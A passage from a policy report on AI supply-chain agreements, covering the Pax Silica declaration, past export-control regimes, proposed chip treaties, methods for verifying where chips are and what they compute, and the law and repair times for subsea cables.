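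This is a step towards a denial rule, which requires agreement on what to control. It is still far from a control list, which must be specific enough for a customs officer to determine whether an item needs a licence. "Production inputs", for example, could mean etching machines or sand. The Dutch and Taiwanese governments, whose consent matters most for chips, are not among the ten. Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) describes the text as political cooperation that creates no tariffs, trade bans or treaty-like obligations. The State Department calls it "a working partnership with a common baseline", which may become true if the working groups produce results.

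### Money, and the case for staying loose

The most concrete project so far is a cargo-checking system that would start in Panama. Shippers would attach tamper-evident digital credentials to shipments of chips, minerals and other AI goods. Software would compare customs papers with X-ray images, and shipments that passed would go through a "Fast Lane" at participating ports. The funding notice, the U.S. Department of State's *Pax Silica Artificial Intelligence Assistance Project* (2026), offers approximately $50 million, "pending availability of funds", for one to three awards. According to the department's *Questions and Answers* (2026), that sum covers both the Panama pilot and the later extension to other countries. Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* puts the request to Congress at $50 billion, which is a thousand times too high, probably through a slip.

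It is unclear whether even the $50 million exists. The U.S. Department of State's public listing for the grant shows expected funding of $0 and a maximum of $50 million. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains as Questions Remain* (2026) could not confirm by 17 November that anyone had received an award. It also could not establish how much of the $250 million Congress had provided for the Pax Silica Fund, which the department announced in March.

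Maxwell (2026), in *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF as Tens of Thousands Protest*, reports mass demonstrations against a planned industrial hub in the Philippines and compares the hub's size to 3,000 football fields. That is about 4,000 acres, a tenth of the area that Bean gives. A government that has promised other countries land for a hub may be unable to provide it because of opposition at home.

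Pax Silica drew criticism early. In *Pax Silica Will Under-Deliver without Further Steps*, Bean found the choice of partners haphazard and the preparation rushed, and doubted that partners trusted the United States to stay committed. Mines and chip factories take five to ten years to pay off, and the administration then had three years left. CEPA, a Washington think tank, called the membership criteria unclear and the commitments vague. In *Pax Silica*, analysts at the Elcano Royal Institute in Madrid read the declaration as ranking countries as allies or clients. On their reading, allies become part of the supply chain and get priority in a disruption, while clients may go on buying on terms that Washington sets. The declaration's text contains no such ranking and does not give signatories priority, so this is an interpretation of American policy.

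Byrappa, Buzna and Kovats (2026), writing for a Hungarian institute in April, identified two structural weaknesses: the absence of Taiwan and the Netherlands, and the bottleneck in refining minerals. The first has since eased, but the refining bottleneck remains because China still dominates the industry. Elcano expects some dependence to last at least a decade even if others build plants now. China's response has been scornful, and Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026) calls the November group an "exclusive small circle".

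In his later essay, Bean accepts much of the criticism that the declaration is non-binding, unfocused, centred on the United States, and missing Canada and Mexico, but he still defends its design. He argues that a loose declaration with separate bilateral deals under it lets the United States ask each partner for what it does best, whether minerals, packaging, ports or capital, and that no single text could set useful obligations for both Panama and South Korea. This is persuasive for investment, because a mine in Australia needs a buyer's contract more than a clause binding Greece.

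The argument is much less persuasive for supply in a shortage, where a promise is useful only if the parties keep it even when that is difficult. The arrangement Bean describes also makes every relationship depend on Washington. If the only firm commitments are bilateral deals with the United States, Japan and the Netherlands owe each other nothing under Pax Silica, and a partner that quarrels with Washington has no other member obliged to help it. Bean wanted contracts, funding or groundbreakings by the initiative's first anniversary in December 2026. The Panama grant comes closest to meeting that goal.

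### How allies have denied supply before

Western governments have refused technology to rivals since early in the Cold War. From 1950 to 1994 they coordinated through CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, which had no treaty and met in Paris with little publicity. By the end it had 17 members, mostly NATO states plus Japan and Australia. Members agreed on lists of goods they would not sell to the Soviet bloc, and each enforced the lists under its own law. Exceptions required unanimous consent, so any member could block a sale by another member's company.

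That veto worked only on sales that governments knew about. In the early 1980s Toshiba Machine of Japan sold the Soviet Union large milling machines, with controllers from the Norwegian company Kongsberg, that could make quieter submarine propellers. The companies had misdescribed the equipment to get it past their own governments' officials. CoCom had no inspectors and no penalties, so punishment was left to national governments. Members also disagreed for decades about the lists, with the United States usually wanting more items than the Europeans. A common adversary held the members together, and they closed the committee after the Soviet Union collapsed.

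Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, began in 1996. It has 42 participating states and covers conventional arms and dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military uses). It is also a political commitment without a treaty. Members keep common lists, but each decides for itself whether to grant a licence, and no member can veto another's decision. Members report certain refusals to one another, and a member is also expected to report when it approves a sale that another has refused.

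Both bodies worked by consensus, with opposite effects. Once an item was on CoCom's list, disagreement blocked its sale. In Wassenaar, members must agree before an item goes on the list, so disagreement about a new technology means that no common control exists and sales continue. Russia is a member, and the arrangement has struggled to add new controls since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. From 2024, the United States, Britain, Japan and several other members put matching controls on quantum computers and some chipmaking tools into their national laws without waiting for Wassenaar. Neither China nor Taiwan has ever been a member. Wassenaar is a poor place to write rules on AI hardware because it includes Russia, one of the states its members most want to restrict, and lacks Taiwan, the main maker of advanced chips.

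Controls on chipmaking machines show how a smaller group of countries can act together. The United States restricted its exports of advanced tools in October 2022, but Chinese factories could still have turned to the Netherlands and Japan, whose companies make machines that have no American substitute. The three governments reached an understanding early in 2023 but never published a text. Japan began requiring export licences for 23 types of equipment in July. In September the Dutch did the same for some of ASML's older lithography machines, which print circuit patterns on silicon, having already withheld the most advanced ones. Neither the Japanese nor the Dutch rules named China.

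Three governments could do this in months because together they controlled the machines. But the pact had gaps. Chinese factories bought heavily from ASML before the new rules took full effect, and the allies had no common position on servicing machines already delivered. It is also hard to say how far the alignment was voluntary, because Washington had a means of pressure that its partners lacked. Its Foreign Direct Product Rule extends American licensing to goods made abroad with American technology, so Dutch negotiators knew that the United States might claim authority over Dutch machines anyway.

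American rules on AI chips have changed too often for allies to rely on them. The controls of October 2022 aimed to keep advanced AI chips out of China. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have sorted countries into tiers and capped how much compute most of them could buy. The Trump administration withdrew it in May, just before companies had to comply. In December 2025, in the same week as the first Pax Silica summit, Washington decided to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. Until then, according to Elcano, the weaker H20 had been the only AI chip Nvidia could legally export to China.

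Elcano interprets the H200 decision as a policy of keeping a "moving gap", in which China may buy chips that newer American ones have overtaken and the revenue pays for the next generation. Bean thought the sale did not fit the stakes just described at the summit. They may both be right, because a policy can make sense for Nvidia and Washington and still leave an ally wondering why it gave up its own sales to China. A Commerce Department rule of January 2026 then moved applications to export such chips to case-by-case review. Among other conditions, exporters had to show that the sales would not leave American customers short. A supply agreement would give similar protection to buyers in Japan or Britain, whom the rule did not protect.

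China has begun to write its own denial rules. On 16 October 2026 it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. The draft would cover deploying restricted models overseas, but not access to them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. It exempts technology already public, and the commerce ministry said most AI technology would stay freely exportable. Exporters of the listed technologies must register in advance until a final list takes effect, according to ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy.

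The Chinese draft and the American chip rules both focus on what crosses a border, which is a weakness because customers can often use a model or a chip without moving it. A rule meant to deny access to chips will mostly change where they are located if it ignores rental. Elcano notes that Chinese-funded data centres in Malaysia and Singapore gave Chinese companies access to advanced chips, although foreign jurisdiction made them unsuitable for sensitive or military work.

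### A non-proliferation treaty for chips

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) contains the most developed proposal for combining these rules. Haydn Belfield, then at Cambridge, proposes a Secure Chips Agreement under which members would sell large quantities of the most advanced AI chips only to states that meet agreed safeguards. An International AI Agency, which does not exist, would develop the safeguards and check compliance. Members would enforce rules on how chips are used by denying new chips to any state that let companies carry out very risky training runs without oversight. That state could regain access by complying.

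Belfield would build this in four phases. Chipmakers and their largest customers would first report who holds each advanced chip, then take responsibility for any chip that went missing in their custody, and later add security features to the hardware. Members would withhold chips from states outside the agency only in the last phase. The early steps would strengthen existing export controls even if governments went no further.

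Belfield models his proposal on Article III of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, which aims to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Under Article III, parties may not export nuclear material or processing equipment without safeguards by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear inspectorate. The NPT attaches this condition to the material, so a supplier could sell uranium for an inspected reactor to a country with uninspected facilities elsewhere. Belfield's version is stricter because it applies the condition to the buyer's whole system of AI regulation. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, an informal body of exporting states, adopted a similar rule only in 1992, when it made inspection of all of a buyer's nuclear material a general condition of sale.

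Chips suit the scheme better than uranium in some respects. Belfield cites research that found between 6 and 59 manufacturers for each type of dual-use nuclear item, while many steps in making advanced chips depend on a single company. Those companies are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, so five governments could start the agreement. Chips also become outdated within a few years, whereas uranium stays useful, so refusing to supply new chips continues to harm even a country that has stockpiled them. The agreement could leave most of the industry unaffected, since AI chips of this class were about one in 400,000 of all chips in 2024.

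The comparison with uranium is weaker when it comes to inspection. Uranium in reactor fuel is usually 3 to 5% fissile and in weapons about 90%, and instruments can measure the difference. But a chip that trains a dangerous model is physically the same as one that forecasts the weather. The usual substitute is to measure the compute used in a training run, which Belfield accepts is only a proxy for what a model can do. A finished model, unlike enriched uranium, is also a file, so a state without the chips to train one may still copy, steal or download someone else's.

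Belfield considers three objections to the agreement. The first is that controls encourage smuggling, more efficient methods and domestic chipmaking. He answers that export controls already do this, that most assessments find little smuggling, and that an independent Chinese supply chain is years or decades away. The second is that the agreement might seem as unequal as the NPT, which lets five states keep nuclear weapons that the others renounce, and that buyers such as Saudi Arabia might resent it. The third is that China might see the agreement as hostile, although it would at least offer China a way to regain access to chips that export controls completely denied it at the time.

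That last answer is weaker now that Washington allows H200 sales to approved Chinese buyers without asking for safeguards. The only remaining reward for accepting safeguards is the newest chip's advantage over an H200. Belfield also expected American support for the controls to last for the foreseeable future. That support may remain, but the controls have changed under commercial pressure, and a treaty partner would want them to be stable.

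Belfield says too little about this inequality. Non-nuclear states accepted the NPT partly because Article IV recognises their right to peaceful nuclear technology and Article VI commits all parties to pursue disarmament. His scheme offers access to chips, which resembles the Article IV right, but it has no equivalent of the disarmament commitment. It could still be fairer than the NPT in one respect, because supplier states would have to accept the same safeguards as their customers, while the NPT does not require the five nuclear powers to accept any. But the sanction is the loss of chips, and no member could realistically impose that on the United States.

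Finally, nuclear inspection came before the treaty. The IAEA was founded in 1957 and had more than a decade of practice when the NPT's drafters wrote it into the text. An agreement among a few allied producers, with conditions for buyers, would resemble the Nuclear Suppliers Group more than the NPT, which almost every state has joined. That model is more limited but probably more practical. It would give members a working denial rule and postpone the use rule until there is an agency that others trust. The proposal also assumes, as Belfield acknowledges, that the most capable models will continue to need the most compute. If better methods could replace hardware, controlling the hardware would matter less.

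### Specimen clauses

A supply clause for AI chips might read:

> A party shall not restrict exports of listed chips to another party unless it disclosed the controls when it joined or gives 90 days' notice with reasons. If deliveries to the parties as a whole fall by more than 10% in a quarter, each producing party shall ensure that its suppliers cut deliveries to every party's customers, including its own, by the same proportion.

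If total deliveries dropped from 1,000,000 H100-equivalents to 800,000, a country and an American cloud company that had each been receiving 50,000 would each get 40,000. Applying the cut to a producing state's own customers ("its own included") would be hard, because producing governments would need legal power to override private contracts, and their largest companies would lobby against giving them that power. The rule would be failing if customers in the producing states got their chips on schedule while customers elsewhere waited longer and longer.

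A denial clause has to close the gaps that CoCom, Wassenaar and the machine controls left:

> Each party shall require a licence to sell, re-export or rent out listed chips, or to give remote access to them, if the user is outside the group. If one party refuses a licence, no other party shall approve essentially the same transaction for three years unless the refusing party agrees. Three-quarters of the parties may add an item to the list. Each listing ends after two years unless three-quarters of the parties renew it.

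The majority vote prevents a single member from freezing the list, as one can in Wassenaar, and the expiry date forces members to drop chips that have become ordinary. A state with a company like ASML would probably demand a veto over items that only it produces, and the other members would be wise to agree, since the rule is useless without that state. The best evidence that the rule is failing is a restricted buyer paying only slightly more for chips than everyone else, because this means it is still getting them. A sudden rise in chip exports to a country with too few data centres to hold them would suggest that the chips are reaching the buyer through that country.

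A use clause binds the members themselves:

> A party shall not carry out a training run above the agreed threshold, or allow one in its territory or by a company under its jurisdiction, until its national authority has reviewed the risks and approved the run in writing. The authority shall apply the same standard to domestic companies, foreign companies and the party's own agencies.

The last two words will cause the most argument because they include the armed forces. Governments could exempt military runs, but each would then be unsure what its rivals were training under the exemption. A cluster of runs declared just below the threshold would suggest that developers were sizing runs to avoid the rule. It would be a worse sign if an authority had approved every application, particularly if the applicants were its own national champions.

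## Checking that compute rules are kept

A government that refuses a profitable chip sale or cancels a large training run will want evidence that the other members have done the same. Verification is how one party to an agreement checks that another is keeping it. For compute, inspectors have to find the chips and confirm that they stay at the locations their owners declared and what they are used for.

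How much checking an agreement needs depends on its rules. Members that promise to supply each other can check delivery records. Members that deny chips to a buyer must also know where each chip ended up. A limit on training runs requires both of these checks and a check on how the chips are used. Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement would also require all three, because it makes supply depend on how the buyer regulates use.

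### A limit of 16 chips

The most demanding proposed treaty comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that regards AI far more capable than humans as a threat to human survival. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) set out a full draft with commentary, but they concede that governments lack the political will for it.

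The draft measures training in operations, the arithmetic steps a chip performs. It would ban any training run above 10²⁴ operations, and any further training of an existing model above 10²³. A run above 10²² would need written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector, both on site. A company in Lyon that wanted to train a modest model would have to show its code and data to an international technical body and wait for American and Chinese approval. The United States and China would also be the first members of the governing council, each with a veto. Other states would keep access to AI chips in return for accepting these terms, though many would probably think this a poor deal. Scher and colleagues suggest basing Taiwan's participation on its nuclear arrangements. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it accepts international inspections through an agreement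 with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

The draft requires any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s to be kept in a declared facility and monitored continuously. Two standard servers with eight H100s each are exempt, but if a third is added in the same building, the rule covers all three. Owners keep their chips. Governments have 120 days to find and register every covered cluster. They must update the register every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips.

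Arithmetic explains why the number is as small as sixteen. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Chips in a real training run spend much of their time waiting for data, so the calculation uses 40% of that speed. A year has about 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds.

16 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 3.15 × 10⁷ ≈ 2 × 10²³ operations a year

At that rate, an unmonitored cluster would reach the approval threshold of 10²² in 18 days but the ban at 10²⁴ only after five years, when its chips would be badly out of date. Scher and colleagues assume 50% use and a less precise number format that doubles the chip's speed, which shortens the times to about a week and two years. If the limit were 1,000 chips instead of 16, an unmonitored owner could break the ban within a month.

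By the same calculation, 16 unmonitored chips would exceed the 10²³ limit on retraining existing models in six months. The commentary justifies the number 16 using the other two limits and does not test it against this one. Lowering the number to eight, which the commentary mentions as a possible revision, would extend the time to a year.

The chip limit is not much lower than 16 H100s because that many cost about $500,000 in 2025, so hardly any private person would own more by accident, and because smaller clusters are harder to find. The training limits are low because better methods keep reducing the compute that a given ability requires. The ban at 10²⁴ operations would have covered between 50 and 100 models that already existed in mid-2025. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute required falls by two-thirds each year. After four years at that rate, a model that once took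 10²⁴ operations would take about 10²², which 16 H100s can perform in roughly three weeks. No chip limit would remain effective for long under those conditions, so the draft also restricts research into more efficient training and better chips. That is probably its least acceptable part, and its drafters say they would rather do without it.

### Finding the chips

Owners would declare their clusters, and inspectors would then compare the declarations with manufacturers' and distributors' sales records. These records are fairly good. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) cite Epoch AI data that trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. They think investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving on the order of a million chips unaccounted for. But inspectors who know who owns a chip may still not know where it is. Epoch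 AI has matched only about 15% of the chips to particular buildings, although it looked only for large ones.

Smuggled chips will not appear in anyone's declaration. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. This is hard to reconcile with Belfield's view that most assessments find little smuggling. The difference matters because someone using 100,000 chips together could break the draft's ban in a day.

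Satellite images help identify large data centres. A data centre with 10,000 H100-equivalents uses about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large chillers, which look out of place on a building of only 2,000 square metres. With 1,000 chips, the cooling units look like those on a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre shipping container. In one test that Koopmanschap and Barten describe, image-recognition software found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that size.

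Electricity records also make large sites easier to identify than small ones. Few buildings draw 10 megawatts day and night, though cryptocurrency miners and some factories do. A site with 100 chips uses about as much power as a medium-sized business, of which there are millions. The times in the table assume the same 40% utilization as the calculation above.

| H100-equivalents in one place | Time to 10²² operations | Time to 10²⁴ operations | Outward signs |
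|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 4 minutes | 7 hours | Very large site, difficult to hide |
| 10,000 | 42 minutes | 3 days | Heavy cooling plant, constant 10 MW load |
| 1,000 | 7 hours | 29 days | Cooling like that of a hospital |
| 100 | 3 days | 289 days | Nothing distinctive |
| 16 | 18 days | 5 years | Nothing distinctive |

Remote detection becomes less reliable below about 10,000 chips, which is more than 600 times the draft's limit. To find smaller clusters, governments would depend on sales records, whistleblowers, interviews and ordinary police work. National police can do this better than foreign inspectors, but every other member would then have to trust those police. Scher and colleagues seem to recognise the difficulty, because their treaty text gives governments 120 days to register everything, while their appendix schedules registration of the smallest clusters for the second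 year.

The figure of 10,000 comes from a single analysis of public images, and intelligence agencies can presumably do better. It also assumes that nobody is trying to hide the sites. Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out a concealed site of 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

### Confirming that they stay put

Inspectors could start now with the low-technology option in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), which is to visit each data centre, count the chips, and install cameras to check that none leave. Scher and Thiergart argue for tracking chips rather than searching for secret data centres, partly because few companies make the chips and partly because several modest sites may be able to train a model together.

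Inspectors could check a random sample of chips instead of counting every one on each visit. Suppose a site declares 10,000 chips and 100 are missing. An inspector who picks 300 serial numbers at random and asks to see those chips has about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. If only ten are missing, the chance falls to about 26%, but even the draft treaty would not monitor so few chips.

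The visits should also be less sensitive than they sound. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a July 2025 Oxford University report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, points out that a person walking through a data centre learns little beyond its layout, equipment and wiring. The report advises governments to keep AI chips away from military hardware so that inspectors have no reason to go near that hardware.

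Remote location checks could replace some visits. A server at a known place sends a chip a coded challenge and times the reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, a reply within 10 milliseconds proves the chip is no more than 1,500 kilometres away. Using several servers narrows the area. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, cites an estimate that a worldwide network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. He expects the software version to need more engineering but no new research. It would show that a chip sold to Singapore had not gone to another continent, but it could not reliably tell whether the chip was in Singapore or Johor. It also relies on a secret key inside the chip, and Scher and Thiergart doubt that today's chips protect the key well enough against a capable state.

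New chips are easier to track than old ones, because three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need and TSMC makes almost all the advanced processors. Inspectors at those factories could record each chip before its first sale. The draft treaty would stop production at any plant where inspectors could not record the chips.

### Confirming what they do

Inspectors can't tell what a chip is computing by looking at it, so they need information about the work itself. Cloud companies already collect some of this information for billing, such as how many chips a customer rents, for how long, and how much data moves between them. Software trained on records like these has recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model. According to Ansari, nobody has systematically tested the software against operators who disguise their work, so it suits a national regulator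 better than a treaty between rivals.

A cruder method is to limit how fast chips can exchange data, since training requires far more of this exchange than answering users' questions does. Inspectors could allow fast connections within groups of, say, 128 chips and only slow ones between groups. Scher and Thiergart think that this would need only minor changes to existing equipment and no access to anyone's code. The method may become less effective over time. Ansari reports that start-ups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds, although it is unclear whether such training can scale to the largest models.

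The most informative method is to check the operator's own account of the work, but that account would contain trade secrets, customers' data and perhaps military plans. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft, proposes a way to keep these secret during checks in existing data centres. Small devices on the network cables turn all passing data into hashes, short codes that change if the data change. The inspecting government receives the hashes, while the operator keeps the data. Later the inspectors choose some hashes at random, and the operator must feed the matching data into a sealed computer with no outside connection. The computer confirms that the data match the hashes, repeats some of the calculations, and releases only the kind of answer both sides agreed on in advance, such as whether the work was training. Much the same method could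 protect the logs of a gateway between two national systems.

The design has not yet been built. Its target cost is less than 10%, and ideally less than 1%, of the cost of the hardware it monitors, but nobody has shown that this is achievable. It would also produce false alarms, since a hardware fault, as well as a violation, may stop a code from matching. Members would have to agree on how to investigate a mismatch before discussing penalties.

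Engineers could also build meters or locks into the chips. A meter would count operations, and a lock would slow or stop the chip if its licence expired. Both would require new chips, which would have to replace the old ones.

| Method | What it can show | Usable with today's hardware? |
|---|---|---|
| Declarations and sales records | Who owns chips, and how many | Yes |
| Satellite images and power data | Where large sites are | Yes, above roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents |
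| Inspectors, cameras and seals | That declared chips are present | Yes |
| Timed location checks | Roughly where a chip is | Soon, with new software |
| Billing records and activity patterns | What kind of work is likely | Yes, if the operator cooperates |
| Slow links between groups of chips | That large training runs are impractical | Probably, with minor changes |
| Network devices and a sealed computer | That the work matches the operator's account | Not yet, though they could be added to existing sites |
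| Meters and locks inside chips | How much a chip has computed | No |

### Two verdicts on the same tools

Harack and colleagues express "cautious optimism" and conclude that governments could verify many AI agreements without speculative advances in technology. Ansari warns of a "readiness gap", because the hardware methods most useful for a treaty are the least developed of the 20 he rates.

Much of the contrast arises because Harack and colleagues count agreements that could be verified, while Ansari counts methods of verification. The agreements that Harack and colleagues consider verifiable today are mostly ones to pool resources, or to share chips and knowledge among states that accept some risk of misuse. Both sources find that rules on what data centres compute are unverifiable now, though Harack and colleagues rate them as verifiable after five years of serious effort. Of Ansari's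 six methods for proving a claim about compute, only physical inspection is ready.

Ansari and Harack and colleagues also share doubts about new devices inside chips. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years for the chips to spread, and puts the total at six to eight years or more. Harack and colleagues also object on political grounds that a government could never be sure a rival's metering device did nothing else, because nobody can fully examine a finished advanced chip without destroying it. They prefer to put the checking devices elsewhere in the data centre. Older factories could make these devices while both sides watch, perhaps after only a few months of focused work. The data would then go to a neutral data centre that the parties build and guard together. Ansari's list does not include network devices of this kind, so his ratings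 do not cover the part of the Oxford plan that depends on them.

Harack and colleagues disagree directly with Ansari about confidential computing, a feature of recent chips that hides data even from the machine's owner while proving which program ran. They think a quick rollout is possible because leading chips already have the feature. Ansari argues that it does not yet work across many chips at once, while a large training run uses thousands, and that its designers did not intend it to resist tampering by an owner with a laboratory. He notes that Nvidia planned to extend it to groups of chips in its next generation, which would address the first problem but not the second. These objections only partly undermine the Oxford plan, which strictly needs the feature only in the neutral data centre, where both sides would guard the machines.

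On present evidence, Ansari is right about what a government could rely on if it signed an agreement next year. The Oxford timetable is plausible but untested, and Harack and colleagues themselves list many open questions about the cost and difficulty of network devices at scale. A sensible agreement would start with rules inspectors can already check, such as those on how many chips each site holds, and bring limits on use into force only after members have tested the equipment in one another's data centres.

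### What eight proposals have in common

Koopmanschap and Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory compared eight proposals, including the November 2025 draft and the Oxford report. Seven include on-site inspectors, and seven include a register of chip locations. Six would track chips from the factory, and six would allow challenge inspections, in which one party demands to see a particular site. Aaron Scher helped write three of the eight, which makes their agreement less impressive.

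The proposals mostly cover monitoring of chips that inspectors already know about. Two of them include no way to find hidden sites. Only the November 2025 draft would move chips into monitored facilities or provide for cutting off outsiders' access to cloud computing, and only two proposals include export controls on chipmaking equipment. These are serious omissions for a plurilateral agreement, because some states will stay outside it and rules for members' chips won't cover them.

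Four of the eight proposals set numerical limits on training, which differ by up to a factor of 1,000. The November 2025 draft bans training above 10²⁴ operations, a second proposal sets the limit at 10²⁵, and two others set it at 10²⁷. Those last two would also cap the speed of any single cluster at the equivalent of roughly 10,000 and 100,000 H100s respectively. Outsiders have some chance of spotting sites of that size. The higher limits would be easier to verify, but if Scher and colleagues are right about how little compute a dangerous model may soon need, such a model could be trained without exceeding them.

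None of the eight examines whether its methods would still work as the amount of compute that matters falls. Koopmanschap and Barten do, and they conclude that the search for hidden sites would fail first, while factory tracking and the monitoring of known chips would hold up better. Their study doesn't cover legal and commercial obstacles, what happens after someone detects a violation, or how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement, which is probably what a negotiator would ask about first.

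### Nuclear safeguards as a model

Writers on chip verification often take the IAEA's safeguards as their model. Under a binding agreement with the agency, a state without nuclear weapons declares all its nuclear material and the places that hold it. Each facility keeps accounts of its material, and inspectors check these against their own measurements. Seals and cameras show whether anyone has moved the material between visits. Scher and colleagues cite the agency's count of more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals.

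The accounting suits chips well. If a data centre starts the year with 20,000 chips, receives 5,000, ships out 1,000 and destroys 200 in front of an inspector, it should hold 23,800. Chips have serial numbers, so the count should be exact. A plant that processes tonnes of uranium or plutonium as powder and liquid always has some measurement error, so inspectors must judge whether a small shortfall is error or theft.

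But inspectors can learn little about undeclared material from good accounts of declared material. Iraq was under safeguards in the 1980s while it ran a secret weapons programme, partly at the same complex that inspectors visited. After the programme was discovered in 1991, the IAEA developed the Additional Protocol, which its board approved in 1997. A state that accepts the protocol must declare much more, including uranium mines and the manufacture of certain equipment, and must admit inspectors to more places at short notice. Inspectors can test surface swabs for traces of uranium or plutonium. The protocol binds only states that choose to join it.

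The comparison between nuclear material and chips is weakest on detection. Uranium and plutonium emit radiation, which detectors at a border may pick up, and they leave particles behind for years. Chips emit nothing distinctive, and a room may show no sign that it once held servers. Ansari compares power monitoring with the IAEA's environmental samples, but this overstates its usefulness, because the electricity signal ends when someone switches off the machines. Sixteen H100s also fit in one cabinet. A chip inspectorate would therefore have to rely less on physical traces than the IAEA does, and more on factory records and informants.

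The other difficulty is that the same chips can do both permitted and forbidden work. Uranium has to pass through an enrichment plant or a reactor before it is useful in a bomb, so inspectors can concentrate on those steps. A data centre can switch from running a model to training one without any visible change to the building. A yearly chip count would not detect the switch, so the draft treaty calls for continuous on-site monitoring. The IAEA uses continuous monitoring at some sensitive plants, but it has only a few hundred of them to consider, and their operators do not have thousands of customers whose data they must protect.

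The most useful lesson from the IAEA may be its standard for seals, which can be broken but not without leaving evidence. Ansari argues that devices for monitoring chips should meet the same standard, because a state might defeat a few of them in a laboratory but could hardly defeat thousands without leaving signs. Such devices are much easier to build than ones that nobody can defeat.

Compute verification may have less time to develop than nuclear verification did. The IAEA's board approved the Additional Protocol 27 years after the Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force. Factory tracking of chips depends on only a handful of companies making them, and Ansari estimates that this advantage could erode between 2032 and 2036.

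## Writing rules for subsea cables

There is already much more law on cables than on chips. Governments agreed a binding convention on cables in 1884, and the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea (UNCLOS) of 1982 has 172 parties, including the European Union. These treaties protect the right to lay and repair a cable. They do less to punish a foreign ship that breaks one, and they set no deadline for a coastal state to let a repair ship into its waters.

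### From route plan to landing

A transoceanic cable project usually takes about 30 months or less. Surveying routes takes three to six months and obtaining permits usually takes six to twelve, according to ITU's *Report of the Working Groups* (2026). Permits are the least predictable stage, and some arrive only when the ship has almost finished laying the cable. Manufacturing takes six to nine months because the factory makes each stretch of cable to suit the seabed on the final route. Loading and sailing add a month or two, and laying takes three to six months.

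The International Advisory Body on Submarine Cable Resilience produced the report and approved it in July 2026. The ITU set up the body in 2024 with the International Cable Protection Committee (ICPC), the industry's association. The timings above come from Telxius, a Spanish cable company.

Brazil and Portugal could each refuse the cable or attach conditions to it, both at the landing station, where it meets the land network, and in the territorial sea. They have less power further out. In its exclusive economic zone (EEZ), a coastal state controls fish, oil and minerals, but other countries' companies may lay and repair cables.

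| Place | Who can license the cable or its repair | Who can prosecute a foreign crew for breaking it |
|---|---|---|
| Beach and landing station | The coastal state | The coastal state |
| Territorial sea, up to 12 nautical miles (22 km) | The coastal state | The coastal state |
| EEZ and continental shelf, up to 200 nautical miles (370 km) and sometimes further for the shelf | Nobody can forbid it, though the coastal state may take reasonable measures to protect its seabed resources | Disputed, as the Eagle S case shows |
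| High seas | No state | The ship's flag state or the crew's home states |

In one country, an operator may have to satisfy the telecoms regulator, the port authorities, the customs service, the environment agency and the navy, each with its own forms. Some governments also demand notice or a permit from repair ships only crossing their EEZ, which is inconsistent with the law of the sea, according to the ITU report.

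### How cables break, and how long repairs wait

The cable industry has long estimated that 150 to 200 faults occur each year. Fishing gear and ships' anchors cause most of them, and earthquakes, underwater landslides and worn equipment cause many of the rest. In February 2023 a single container ship dragging its anchor in bad weather cut four cables near Shantou in China. The consequences of a fault depend on how many other cables a country has. When a volcanic eruption cut Tonga's only international cable in January 2022, the country was almost entirely offline for weeks.

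To repair a cable, engineers on land first locate the break by sending light down the fibre and timing its reflection. This and other tests take one to three days. The maintenance company then typically takes three to five days to find a ship, load matching spare cable and obtain permits, and the ship takes another two to five days to arrive. The crew hooks the cable or lifts it with an underwater robot, cuts out the damaged part and splices in a new length. The ship may have to hold still for 24 hours or more at each joint, so the crew must wait for calm weather. Finally, the crew reburies the cable and tests it.

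By these figures, a ship should be on site within 6 to 13 days. But the best-known repair statistic, from the ICPC, is a global average of more than 50 days. Published figures measure different things, even when they come from the same report.

| Figure | What it describes |
|---|---|
| Under 20 days in 2012, over 50 in 2024 | Worldwide mean time before a repair begins (ICPC data) |
| About 8 days | Average time before a repair begins in the United Kingdom |
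| 3 to 5 days | Typical response to a fault in the North Atlantic |
| 12 to 18 days | Possible response to a similar fault off West Africa |
| 24 to 48 hours | Usual arrival of a standby ship in the core of the Yokohama Zone in East Asia |
| Up to 8 weeks | One company's estimate of the approvals alone for a Red Sea repair in 2024 |

Even the West African figure is far below the global mean. The regional figures presumably cover normal repairs by an available ship, while the mean includes repairs that waited for permits, for another job to finish or for a war zone to become safe. A few waits of several months can raise a mean a lot. The Red Sea repair, off a coast where Houthi forces were attacking ships, was not finished until July 2024, four months after the company gave its estimate.

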